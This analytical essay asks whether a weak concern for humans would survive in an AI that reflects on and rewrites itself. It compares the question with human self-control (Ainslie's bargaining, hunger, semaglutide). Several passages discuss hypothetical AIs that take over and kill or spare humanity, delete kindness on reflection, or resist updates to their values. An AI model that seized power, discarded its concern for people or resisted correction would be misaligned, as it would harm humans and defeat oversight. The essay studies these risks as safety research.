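# Would weak values survive in an AI that can rewrite itself? Where the comparison with human inner bargaining holds and fails

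## Why human inner conflict is used to predict what an AI will do with its weaker values

Some writers treat people as evidence about whether an AI that cares slightly about something, such as living humans, would still care after it gained the ability to examine and rewrite itself. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing in their values line by line, and training may leave a system with a few strong aims and many weak ones. People also have a mixture of strong and weak motives, and the weak ones often last a lifetime.

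Suppose an AI gives a millionth of its concern to the humans alive today and the rest to unrelated projects. If it grows more capable, studies how its own mind works, and rebuilds the parts it considers flawed, will it still have that small concern for humans?

A minor value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, but far less than its main aims. The strength of a value is how much it counts in the agent's choices, and its share is the fraction of resources or decisions actually devoted to it. Strength and share can differ. For example, a man may be fond of a distant cousin but never call him. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own instructions, code or goals, and reflection means examining one's own values to decide which to keep.

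### What a millionth could buy

A millionth of a very powerful AI's resources would be enormous by human standards. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in September 2025, gives rough estimates for AIs that have seized all power and are covering the Earth with industry. Sparing humans would probably slow these AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital emulations of their brains, might take nearer a trillionth. So an AI that really devoted a millionth of its resources to humans would be setting aside at least a thousand times what it needs to spare them.

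The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He wrote that an AI would gain so little by pushing humans aside for materials that even a tiny preference about them, for or against, would matter more. If he is right, what happens to humans depends heavily on whether the AI has such a preference and keeps it.

### Christiano's argument from the human case

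Christiano made the fuller argument in 2023, in an online exchange with Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were too confident in predicting that an AI would have no concern for humans at all. He used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense wants the actual cows to have what they want, rather than just enjoying the sight of cows in a field.

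Christiano's evidence comes from humans, the only example of a smart mind he could point to. He thought it safe to say that humans together would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weak agents. People kill cows because it helps with some other goal of theirs, but they would not do it for arbitrarily small gains.

The argument from humans to AI relies on minds being messy. Suppose an agent has many preferences that vary more or less independently. Then each one is another chance for some kindness to appear. A formula that Christiano does not use illustrates the reasoning. If each of N independent preferences has probability p of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million and N at a million, that is about 63 percent. If the preferences are instead either all kind or all not, the chance is one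 in a million. Christiano added that selection puts almost no pressure on so slight a concern, since having it barely disadvantages the agent.

He also suggested modeling an agent as an economy of subagents, an idea that recurs throughout this debate. One can then ask what fraction of the subagents are kind, or were kind before they struck a bargain with the rest. The second version of the question allows for the possibility that the bargain changes how much the kind ones count.

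Christiano thought that arguments about the peculiarities of human history could bring the chance of a kind AI down to about 50 percent, or somewhat lower, but nowhere near zero. As Soares understood this reasoning, seeing one kind mind justifies starting at roughly 50 percent for the next, and such arguments could lower that to perhaps 10 percent but not to 0.1 percent. Christiano still put about a 50 percent chance on an AI takeover killing billions of people. He also conceded that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were a real handicap in that training, enough training would eventually remove it.

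### Soares's reply

Soares agreed that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way would give living humans a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he denied that humans themselves have the required kind of concern. If he is right, Christiano has no example of such concern, because humans were his only one.

He guessed that people who met a young alien species would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship before simply fulfilling their desires. Similarly, he might spend five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could set the fish on a path to becoming something more like friends.

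The fish example illustrates a general mechanism, which is the part of the exchange most relevant to minor values. An agent can have a real preference for some outcome and still devote no resources to it, because its other preferences favour a similar outcome more. Greenblatt's figure of a billionth is an estimate of what it would take to keep humans rather than not bother. An AI with Soares's attitude to fish would instead compare humans as they are with whatever improved version of them it would rather have.

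Christiano answered that ordinary helpers consult the creatures they are helping and try something else if the creatures hate the help. Soares conceded a little, allowing at least a one in a thousand chance that an unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. They did not settle whether the commonsense way of caring about others is simple enough that many kinds of mind would arrive at it, or is one specific way among a great many that are close but different. I would call this the crux if a second question didn't underlie it.

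The second question is whether a weak value would last. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it briefly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans are willing to care at least a little about nearly any concept they meet, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a quirk of our species, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal ancestry. They add in a footnote that even if a young AI had something like it, they would mostly not expect it to survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself. They give no argument in the footnote, but the human comparison does have a real gap here, because people are evidence only that a slight concern can arise and last in creatures that cannot rewrite themselves.

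### A mind as a coalition

People who expect a weak motive to hold out against strong ones usually treat the mind as a coalition of values, in which several values jointly determine what one agent does, by compromise or by taking turns. Someone who loves both the sea and the mountains can look for a lake with hills around it, or go to the coast one summer and the Alps the next. A weak value can last in such a coalition because removing it would do little to further the strong ones. The psychologist George Ainslie explains self-control as bargaining between a person's present and later motives.

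The version closest to machine learning is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), uses friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. Enough of these episodes create a lasting influence on the person's decisions that becomes active around friends. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard.

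David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) extends this account to adulthood. A baby's first shards are little more than reflexes, such as reaching for a bright red disk because red disks have turned out to be lollipops. With more experience, the reflexes link up, apply to more situations and begin to involve planning. Udell thinks it is useful at this stage to model the large shards as negotiators. They must all act through the same body, and each is affected by what the others do with it.

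In one of Udell's examples, a student turns down a prestigious law school because it would feed an egotistical streak that the student dislikes. In effect, the student's other values block the choice while they are still strong enough to do so. In another, a drinker swings between avoiding bars and binging. Udell's reading is that a coalition of other shards keeps the drinking shard inactive by avoiding anything that would trigger it, but loses control when a bottle comes into view.

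Udell then applies this to AI. If training produced some shards of human value along with many alien ones, the human ones would be "our representatives on the inside", and as the system grew smarter they would bargain for what people care about. Even a small share of the reachable universe would be a great deal. This is the most hopeful form of the inference from human inner conflict, but another passage in the same essay counts against it. Udell writes that shards capable of planning will completely route around smaller ones that cannot plan, wherever their ends conflict. A minor value might well be one of those smaller shards. Udell also thought that, on priors, the theory would probably not work out.

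Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) shows how little a weak value might gain from belonging to the coalition. It describes a hypothetical AI that developers reward for approaching diamonds. The AI ends up with a dominant diamond shard, others for power, reward and games, and a weak one for human approval. These shards interfere with each other. For example, the AI may stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. So the shards settle on a single utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Turner calls this agreement a "values handshake".

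Only the shards that are active during the handshake take part in it. The approval shard is active mainly near humans, in the surroundings of early training, and by then the AI in the story has already started killing everyone. Wanting approval is different from kindness, though, and Turner did not offer the story as a forecast. He also left open how the diamond shard could keep other shards from removing it. If that problem is unsolved for the strongest value, there is little reason to expect a weak one to be protected.

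### Three differences between people and a self-modifying AI

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who draws on research about the human brain, wrote in 2023 about what could keep an AI's goals stable over the long run. He thought a system with several goals could well collapse to having only one as it reflected and modified itself. Humans don't do this, but he noted that they have limited intelligence and a limited ability to change themselves.

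Herd thought people are fairly stable, at least in the short term. Most people who gain or lose a religion keep any goal they had of helping others and change only their beliefs about how to do it. But human lives are short, and Herd left open whether people's goals would hold over a much longer time. People may also keep their goals only because they continue to get reward signals, such as the burst of dopamine that comes from making somebody happy.

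Herd presented these as possibilities. He had found little work on the problem, and in a note he added in September 2024, he wrote that he had still found none on stability in complex minds with many goals.

Continuing reward is one form of enforcement, by which I mean a process outside the agent's choice that keeps a motive active or restores it after the agent has suppressed it. Hunger is the clearest example, since it comes back whatever the person has resolved. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes a test for enforcement in machines. He imagines deleting the sentence that states an AI's value, such as a line in its prompt, and waiting to see whether anything restores it. In most present systems, he says, nothing does. The test gives a clearer result for written instructions than for habits that training has put into a model's parameters, the numbers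 that determine its behaviour, because deleting a line of text leaves those habits in place.

The effect of self-modification is harder to judge, since it could also protect a value. Turner's diamond AI foresees that certain updates would make it care less about diamonds, so it avoids them. An AI might protect a minor value in the same way if its stronger values did not conflict with it. Herd was more doubtful, writing in a comment on Garrett Baker's *Value drift threat models* (2023) that this kind of stability is likely to hold only for the most central goal, and that "for everything else we have no idea". He does expect the question to come up in practice. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he judges that advanced systems built on language models will probably reason about their own goals eventually, unless the approach to building them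 changes.

Calendar years are a poor measure of an AI's life, because it could go through many rounds of redesign in the time a person takes to change careers. Baker imagines an AI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to match human interests exactly. The AI builds a successor, which builds another. An interest in tools and power survives every round because the world keeps rewarding it, but once the AI is powerful enough, nothing outside it reliably pushes it to care about humans. Baker allows that the AI might notice its values changing and stop the change, but it might also see the change as moral progress.

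### Deleted, starved or changed

"Would the value survive?" runs together several outcomes, and the arguments above are often about different ones.

An AI that can rewrite itself may delete a weak value. *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) describes an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but reaches colder conclusions when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. On reflection, it decides that the game theory is right, removes the kindness and replaces it with other tools that serve the same function. Soares calls his specific examples implausible and defends only the general point that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can lead to large differences in what it ends up wanting. In his human example, somebody who loves sneering at outsiders, and has only a hint of doubt about it, may give up the sneering after reflection. The stronger value therefore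 does not always win, which is somewhat reassuring, but a weak value cannot be relied on to survive.

The AI may also keep the value but give it no share, and Greenblatt lists ways this could happen. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be in an industrial race in which any one that stopped to spare humans would lose a substantial part of its resources. Or the AI might never get round to it, as people and organisations almost never get round to their very smallest and least demanding priorities. Greenblatt guesses that the AI is about 85 percent likely to have some small motivation to keep humans alive, counting motives that come from trade with other powerful beings, and that there is about a 20 percent chance such a motivation would not be enough. Together these give a roughly 70 percent chance that the motivation exists and suffices. A commenter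 who shared many of his intuitions could not go above 10 to 15 percent for the motivation existing at all, so Greenblatt's figures are best read as one person's judgement.

The remaining possibility is that the value survives and keeps a share, but its meaning changes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who love nature would still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too. It might also decide that nearly all animals count as people, and build a paradise for nematodes.

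Oliver Habryka, who joined the 2023 exchange, compared this to what happened to gods. Many people stopped caring about gods because they came to think that the concept did not describe anything, not because they decided to be callous towards them. He expected the concept of "the preferences of existing weak agents" to break down in a similar way when a much more capable mind thought it through. Christiano doubted that humans, given time to reflect, would eliminate 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings. Neither man had a way to check his prediction. The change Habryka described would also be the hardest outcome to detect from the outside, because an AI that had undergone it could truthfully say that it still cared about people.

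## A smoker who bargains with later selves

People cannot delete a motive they want to be rid of. Many smokers decide to stop, mean it, light up a few hours later, and decide again the next morning. George Ainslie's theory of intrapersonal bargaining treats this as a repeated game between a person's present and later motives. The theory explains how two opposed motives can both last for decades in one person, and the argument from humans to AI depends on roughly this kind of persistence.

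### Why the smoker changes her mind

The theory starts from how a reward loses value when someone has to wait for it. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, k is the person's impatience, and V is what the reward is worth to that person now. Value falls steeply over the first stretch of waiting and slowly after that. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Standard economics assumes exponential discounting instead, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its remaining value with each further day of delay.

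A smoker with k = 1 per day values a cigarette at 60 when she smokes it and abstaining at 100, but the benefit of abstaining comes a day later. (These numbers are invented, not Ainslie's.) With the cigarette in her hand, she compares 60 with 100/2 = 50, and smokes. Five days earlier, the same rewards were worth 60/6 = 10 and 100/7 = 14.3, so she planned to abstain. Her preference flips half a day before the cigarette, when both options are worth 40, even though she has learned nothing new.

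An exponential discounter whose rewards lost half their value with each day of delay would also prefer the cigarette today, by 60 to 50. But she would have preferred it five days earlier too, by about 1.9 to 1.6. She would want to smoke however far off the choice was, so her earlier and later selves would agree.

The flip also occurs in animals. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave each of six hungry pigeons 40 to 45 one-minute trials a day. The birds chose between a short spell of access to grain and a longer spell that began four seconds later. The experimenters varied the delay before the short spell from 0 to 12 seconds but kept the four-second gap. As the delay grew, every bird switched from the short spell to the long one, according to Ainslie's website, Picoeconomics.

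People do something similar with money. In a 1983 study by Ainslie and Varda Haendel, people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often dropped that preference when both payments were delayed by another three years. Ainslie points out that even the sooner payment was a year away, so the cause many theorists give for such reversals, a surge of appetite when a reward is within reach, cannot be the whole explanation.

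### Tying one's own hands

Someone who expects her preference to flip has a reason to act before it does. Pigeons can manage a simple version of this. *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (Ainslie, 2009) describes an experiment in which pecking a red key brought pigeons a small reward soon, and leaving it alone brought a larger one later. Pecking a green key beforehand did nothing except stop the red key from appearing, and some of the pigeons learned to peck it. The larger reward was worth more to them at that earlier moment, so they needed no insight into their own impulsiveness.

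People have more varied ways of committing themselves. They buy tempting food in small packets even though bulk is cheaper, and set themselves deadlines for term papers and unpleasant medical tests. The smoker could leave her cigarettes with a colleague, but she can buy more on the way home. Social pressure does not help with a habit she can hide. Looking away from the temptation works only briefly, and Ainslie elsewhere compares it to holding one's breath.

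These devices are about as close as most people come to deliberately modifying themselves in daily life. They mostly limit the opportunity to smoke, so the craving is still there if the opportunity comes back.

### Treating today as a test case

Ainslie's main proposal is that people can resist temptation with the cigarette in plain view, and without any device to restrain them, by treating today's choice as a test case for a series of similar choices. Suppose the smoker faces this choice every day. He adds up the present value of smoking every day, then does the same for abstaining every day.

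| Days she considers together | Smoking every day | Abstaining every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 110 | 108.3 |
| 4 | 125 | 128.3 |

Over four days, abstaining is worth more than smoking: 100 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 128.3, against 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 125. She is as impatient as before, but smoking has the advantage only for the cigarette she could smoke right now, and the later days all favour abstaining.

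Ainslie acknowledges that the smoker has a loophole. She could smoke today and abstain from tomorrow on. That plan is worth 60 + 78.3 = 138.3 to her, more than either of the others. To resist it, she has to doubt that she would carry it out. If she smokes today because today is special, she has reason to expect that tomorrow will be too.

Ainslie models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but all do better over time if they keep cooperating. The players here are the same person on successive days. A lapse does harm by making the smoker less confident that she will abstain later, rather than by provoking her later selves to retaliate. Without that confidence, she has little reason to hold out now.

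Smoking today gains her 10, and abstaining instead of smoking on the next three days is worth 13.3 to her now. A lapse today therefore stops being worthwhile only if it lowers her chance of abstaining on those days by more than 75 percentage points. If she considers thirty days instead of four, a drop of about 14 points is enough. So a resolution that covers many days can survive a good deal of doubt about whether one cigarette leads to the next.

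A clear line also helps. A smoker can tell some cigarettes from none, but a dieter has to eat something and can always find a reason why this meal doesn't count. This fits figures Ainslie cites, in which most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, but only 5 percent of overweight dieters lose weight lastingly. Food and tobacco differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

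### What the experiments on series found

In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar water immediately. The other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each choice determined one reward. In the other half, each choice determined the next three rewards, and the rat could not choose again until it had received them all.

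The rats chose the delayed reward more often when each press determined three rewards. The difference was largest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres of sugar water, a range in which the rats did not strongly prefer either lever. It was clear in the first half of the experiment (p < .001) and weaker in the second (p = .03). Rats presumably don't choose on principle, so this is decent evidence that the effect comes from how they discount and does not depend on culture or reasoning. A later experiment, *Effects of Reward Bundling on Male Rats' Preference for Larger–Later Food Rewards* (2013), found a significant effect for bundles of nine rewards but not for bundles of three. The rats given bundles of nine were also more patient afterwards, when they went back to single rewards.

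In the best-known human experiment, from 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount a week later. Students who had to choose at the start for all five weeks were much more likely to take the larger amount than students who chose afresh each week. The same happened with slices of pizza.

One problem with this design is that five rewards are worth more in total than one, and people are more patient about large sums. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, avoided this by keeping the totals fixed. They offered 252 adults online a hypothetical choice between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. With a single payment, people would on average wait about 266 days for the larger sum. With three instalments, they would wait 443 days for the first payment,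 with the same gap between payments, and with nine they would wait 715. These results were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicted, though people varied too much for the study to show a precise match.

In all of these experiments, however, the experimenter tied the choices together. A smoker has to tie her own choices together, just by seeing today's cigarette as a precedent. Kirby and Guastello tried to reproduce this by telling a third group that their first choice would probably predict their later ones, while leaving them free to change their minds. According to Stein and Madden, the suggestion had a statistically significant effect on choices about pizza but not on choices about money. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues did find an effect on choices about money when they made the same suggestion to cigarette smokers.

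*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found only four experiments on choosing in series, three of which had positive results. In the two studies that included a suggestion, forcing people to choose the whole series had a larger effect than suggesting that they see it as one. A smoker may also think of the series as future illness to avoid, which could matter. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied 302 smokers and found that bundling choices into a series increased the weight they gave to delayed losses more than to delayed gains.

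So there is good evidence that series make people more patient, but much less evidence that people create the series in their own heads. Ainslie concedes that this second step "does not lend itself to experimental test" and supports it partly with thought experiments.

Many economists prefer a different account of the reversals. In David Laibson's model, people discount rewards exponentially, except that a reward gets a sudden boost when it is imminent. The model predicts that people will change their minds at the last moment, and it is mathematically easier to work with. Ainslie objects that it cannot explain how an impatient person becomes patient by thinking about a series of choices.

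His illustration uses four rewards of 10 units each, spaced ten time units apart. Both discount curves are set so that the first reward, ten time units away, is worth 1 now. With exponential discounting, all four together are worth 1.11. With hyperbolic discounting, they are worth 2.15, and ten such rewards would be worth 3.08. He accepts as a drawback of his model that knowing all of a person's incentives is not enough to predict what she will do, because her choice also depends on what she predicts about herself. This makes the theory harder to refute.

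### Why the craving survives

Suppose the smoker considers the four days together and abstains. Tomorrow, a cigarette within reach will again be worth 60 to her, and abstaining from that one cigarette will again be worth 50. Her resolve is enough to overcome the craving each time, but it doesn't lower the 60. The craving returns every day, is strongest when a cigarette is near, and can't be deleted by any of her other motives.

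Ainslie argues that motives with contradictory aims can each survive in one person because none of them dominates at all times. Udell's drinker, who avoids bars until a bottle comes into view, is a good example. The drinker's or smoker's losing motive may get no share for months while keeping much of its strength.

But Ainslie also expects options that never win to drop out eventually, which is a serious problem for applying his model to minor values. The smoker's craving is the stronger of her two motives for half a day at a time, so it is not weak in the relevant sense. If the cigarette were worth only 40, it would lose to abstaining even when she was holding it. An AI might give a millionth of its concern to humans. If that proportion is the same at every moment, this concern is never the stronger motive. Ainslie's model then gives no reason to expect it to last, unless something else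 restores it as the body restores hunger.

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he does argue that a person might not want complete victory over her temptations, for one reason: a will that is too efficient spoils appetite. Many pleasures depend on an appetite that takes time to build, so someone who always takes the most direct route to a reward gets it before she wants it enough to enjoy it. A reader who starts a detective novel at the last page, for example, finds out who did it before she has had time to become curious.

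Rules have other drawbacks. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (Ainslie, 2003) links compulsiveness to the habit of treating every choice as a precedent. Ainslie adds on his website that an interest in staying sober will fail if it rules out too much present comfort. So a sensible person has some reason to leave a few unruly motives alone. Because this reason is practical, it would apply to an AI only if the AI also needed something like appetite to get what it wanted.

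### One permanent edit

Suppose the smoker could make a single permanent edit to her own motives, which no one in Ainslie's theory can do. This extension of the example is not his.

If she makes the edit five days ahead, she prefers abstaining by 14.3 to 10, so she removes the craving. If she makes it with a cigarette in her hand and thinks only about today, she prefers smoking by 60 to 50, so she might remove her resolve, meaning her habit of treating today as a test case. After that, she would judge each day's cigarette on its own and smoke it. Her values are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on which motive is stronger when she makes the edit.

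If she smokes at the same hour every day and judges only by the next cigarette, her craving is stronger than her resolve for the twelve hours before she smokes and weaker for the other twelve. An edit made at a random hour would be equally likely to favor either one.

A permanent edit, however, favours the resolve, because one decision settles a whole series of choices, as it did for the students who had to choose for all five weeks. If she has a cigarette in her hand but counts the next four days, she still rates a lifetime without cravings above a lifetime without resolve, by 128.3 to 125. If she counts three days or fewer, she removes the resolve. She would most like to remove the craving starting tomorrow, which she rates at 138.3, but if she can keep postponing the edit, she may never make it.

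She could also edit her impatience. Ainslie briefly considers people who could directly change how they discount the future, and thinks they would exploit this ability at once. A child could make a birthday two months off feel only one month away. If the smoker lowered k from 1 to anything below two thirds, she would prefer to abstain even when she considers today alone. She would still have the craving, but it would never again be her strongest motive, and by Ainslie's reasoning it should then fade. An agent can evidently lose a motive by editing something else. People can't lose a motive this way if Ainslie is right that the hyperbolic curve is too basic to human motivation to be replaced.

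If a smoker can't edit her own motives, the one that loses always gets another chance. If she gives in on Monday, she can recover her resolve by Tuesday, and if she abstains, the craving will return. If she could edit her motives permanently, one that was strongest for only a few hours could decide for good whether she smokes.

### Whether this is really bargaining

Ainslie summarised his theory in a journal article in 2005. A commentator in the same journal agreed that a commitment has force partly because what a person does now helps predict what she will do later. But the commentator argued that this can be true without any analogy to bargaining between people, and was unconvinced by the picture of the will as a competition between transient selves. On this view, the smoker is one agent who makes forecasts about herself and acts on them.

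Ainslie's general reply, in *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), was that he could fit every mechanism of self-control his commentators specified into his own framework. In later work he gives a more specific answer, granting that a future self cannot retaliate but holding that a loss of confidence poses the same threat. He compares this to nations that avoid using even one nuclear weapon, though no authority forces them to, because they fear that nuclear war would then become general.

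I think the objection is partly right. Real bargainers can hold out for better terms or refuse to deal with someone who cheated them, but Tuesday's smoker can do neither to Monday's. Udell's hope that shards of human value would bargain on our behalf inside an AI depends on parties that can do something like this, and Ainslie's model does not include them. The objection doesn't affect Ainslie's explanation of why the craving survives, which requires only the shape of the discount curve and a new cigarette each day.

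Bulley and Schacter (2022) find Ainslie's account compelling overall but unclear about which mental processes carry out the self-prediction, and they call for mechanisms that researchers can test. The main rival theories also have gaps. Roy Baumeister and others, for example, treat willpower as a strength that grows with practice and tires with use, like a muscle. Ainslie asks why people wouldn't use that strength to pursue the tempting option instead.

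The comparison with AI has a further limit. Ainslie says that farsighted and shortsighted motives can exist side by side in a person looking at the same cigarette, but they conflict only because their relative strength changes as the cigarette gets closer. An AI's values may all be active at once, with relative strengths that stay the same from one hour to the next. In that case, waiting would not help the weaker ones, and they could gain influence only by bargaining with stronger values present at the same time.

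## Hunger, and the drugs that turn it down

A dieter's body makes her hungrier when she eats too little, so her hunger persists without any bargaining among her motives. Semaglutide, which US regulators approved for treating obesity in 2021, lets people reduce their hunger for as long as they keep taking it. Its use therefore provides some evidence about what people do when they can edit a motive.

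### How the body responds to a diet

Several hormones affect how hungry a person feels. Fat cells release leptin, which acts on the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, to reduce eating and increase energy use. The gut releases peptide YY, which also reduces eating, and ghrelin, which makes people hungry. When someone loses fat, her leptin and peptide YY fall and her ghrelin rises, so she gets hungrier and burns less energy. According to the *International Society of Sports Nutrition position stand* on weight-loss diets, the changes in the gut hormones are about as large whether people lose weight by eating less, exercising, or both.

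In *Long-Term Persistence of Hormonal Adaptations to Weight Loss* (2011), Sumithran, Prendergast and colleagues tested whether these changes fade. They enrolled 50 overweight or obese adults without diabetes. For eight weeks, the participants replaced all their meals with a diet formula and two cups of low-starch vegetables a day, about 500 to 550 calories in total. Those who lost at least a tenth of their weight then returned to ordinary food over two weeks and spent a year trying to keep the weight off, with advice from a dietitian.

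The researchers tested the participants before the diet, at week 10 and at week 62. Each time, they fasted overnight, gave blood and ate the same breakfast. Over the next four hours, they gave more blood and rated their hunger on a 100-millimetre line.

Sixteen people dropped out or lost too little weight, which left 34. On average they lost 13.5 kg by week 10 and regained 5.5 kg over the following year. Their leptin fell by about 65 percent during the diet, and a year later it was still about 36 percent below its starting level. Ghrelin was still higher than before the diet, and peptide YY was even lower than at week 10. Participants were hungrier at week 10 than at the start, and their hunger did not decline significantly over the next year. By week 62 they were also thinking about food significantly more than before the diet.

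Some of the fall in leptin is expected because participants still had less fat, but the fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for fat mass. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't dieted, and the third of participants who didn't finish may have responded differently. One hormone, pancreatic polypeptide, changed in the direction that reduces eating.

*Can a Higher Protein/Low Glycemic Index vs. a Conventional Diet Attenuate Changes*, a three-year study of dieters, found less persistent hormone changes. Peptide YY no longer differed significantly from its starting level after six months, nor did ghrelin after two years. Participants' appetite before breakfast showed no clear overall change. The body resists weight loss, but researchers haven't settled how long the resistance lasts or how strongly people feel it.

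Hunger differs from an ordinary weak motive because neglect makes it stronger. Suppose someone has a main aim with strength 10 and a lesser motive with strength 1, and each day she acts on whichever is stronger. If both strengths are fixed, she never acts on the lesser motive. But suppose the lesser motive gains 1 for every day she neglects it, and drops back to 1 when she satisfies it. After ten days of neglect its strength is 11, so she acts on it on the eleventh day, and on every eleventh day after that. Ainslie expects a motive that never wins to drop out, but this one wins regularly, so it avoids that.

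### Why a dieter's children still get hungry

Sumithran and colleagues point out that these hormonal changes would help a lean person when food was scarce. Over many generations, people whose bodies responded weakly to food shortages were presumably more likely to starve and so left fewer children.

Evolution therefore preserves hunger in a second way. If a woman resists her hunger for forty years, or takes a drug that suppresses it, the genes she passes on don't change, so her children develop the same hormonal system and get about as hungry as they would have anyway. But an AI that deleted one of its motives could pass the change on to every copy of itself.

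But evolution enforces only what helped our ancestors reproduce, and many of a person's weaker values didn't. A stamp collector's children are not born loving stamps. If Christiano is right that selection puts almost no pressure on a slight concern for weaker creatures, selection would also do almost nothing to restore that concern if it disappeared. If the concern keeps reappearing in children, that is probably because it comes with something selection does maintain, such as pleasure in being liked. Parents, teachers and friends also encourage it, which is another form of enforcement that a person doesn't choose.

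### What happens when people stop taking the drug

GLP-1 is another gut hormone that reduces appetite. Semaglutide activates the same receptors and stays in the body long enough for people to need only one injection a week. It lets them partly edit a drive, since they can turn their hunger down but not remove the system that produces it.

In the STEP 1 trial, 1,961 adults with obesity or excess weight took semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, with regular counselling on diet and exercise. Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2022) followed 327 of them for a year after the injections and counselling ended (*Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide*). The semaglutide group had lost 17.3 percent of their starting weight. They regained 11.6 percentage points, about two thirds of the loss, and ended 5.6 percent below where they began. The placebo group had lost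 2 percent and regained nearly all of it.

These are averages. Among the people weighed at the end, 48 percent of the semaglutide group were still at least 5 percent lighter than at the start, compared with 23 percent of the placebo group.

This study stopped the counselling at the same time as the drug, so it cannot separate their effects. Another trial, STEP 4, isolated the drug's effect by continuing everyone's counselling. All the participants took semaglutide for 20 weeks and lost an average of 10.6 percent of their weight. The researchers then randomly switched some of them to a placebo. Over the next 48 weeks, according to *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption*, people who stayed on semaglutide lost a further 7.9 percent, while people on the placebo gained 6.9 percent, so counselling was evidently not enough to replace the drug.

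The newest reviews agree that people regain weight but differ on how much. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, pooled 37 studies of people who had stopped taking weight-loss drugs and found that they regained an average of 0.4 kg a month. People who had taken semaglutide or tirzepatide, a newer drug that also activates GLP-1 receptors, regained 0.8 kg a month, but they had also lost much more weight. The researchers project that this group would return to their starting weight about a year and a half after stopping. This is an extrapolation, because only one of the 37 studies, a small one, followed people for more than a year.

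*Post-cessation Weight Regain After Weight Management Medications*, a meta-analysis from June 2026, found that people regained about 7 percent of their body weight after stopping semaglutide and 13 percent after stopping tirzepatide. The semaglutide figure is lower than the one from the STEP 1 extension. Most of the studies it included used records from routine care, where people who seem to have stopped may have restarted, changed drugs or had surgery. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, a systematic review from October 2026, gives this as a reason not to combine such records with trials into a single rate.

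West and colleagues also found that people regained weight faster after drugs than after diet and exercise programmes, by about 0.3 kg a month, even when both groups had lost the same amount. Perhaps people who lose weight without a drug have to practise resisting hunger, and some of that practice stays with them. But the comparison was between separate sets of trials, so other differences between the participants could explain the result.

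Weight is only indirect evidence about hunger. According to *Restoring Satiety After GLP-1/GIP Pharmacotherapy*, a May 2026 review, it remains unclear whether the body's hunger signals return to normal after treatment. Still, we would expect the regain if semaglutide suppresses hunger but leaves its source intact. Surgery on the stomach or gut may be closer to a permanent edit, since Sumithran and colleagues report well-documented benefits for appetite hormones and hunger as well as weight.

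West and colleagues cite estimates that about half of people with obesity who start a GLP-1 drug stop within a year. When a dieter stops her injections, her hunger comes back without her doing anything.

### The same drug and the craving for alcohol

The smoker who bargains with her later selves would not need a resolution if a drug made her craving too weak to make her smoke. Two recent trials suggest that semaglutide weakens the craving for alcohol.

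Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, studied 48 adults who were not seeking treatment for their drinking. Half took low doses of semaglutide for nine weeks and half took a placebo. The semaglutide group reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but there was no sign that they drank on fewer days.

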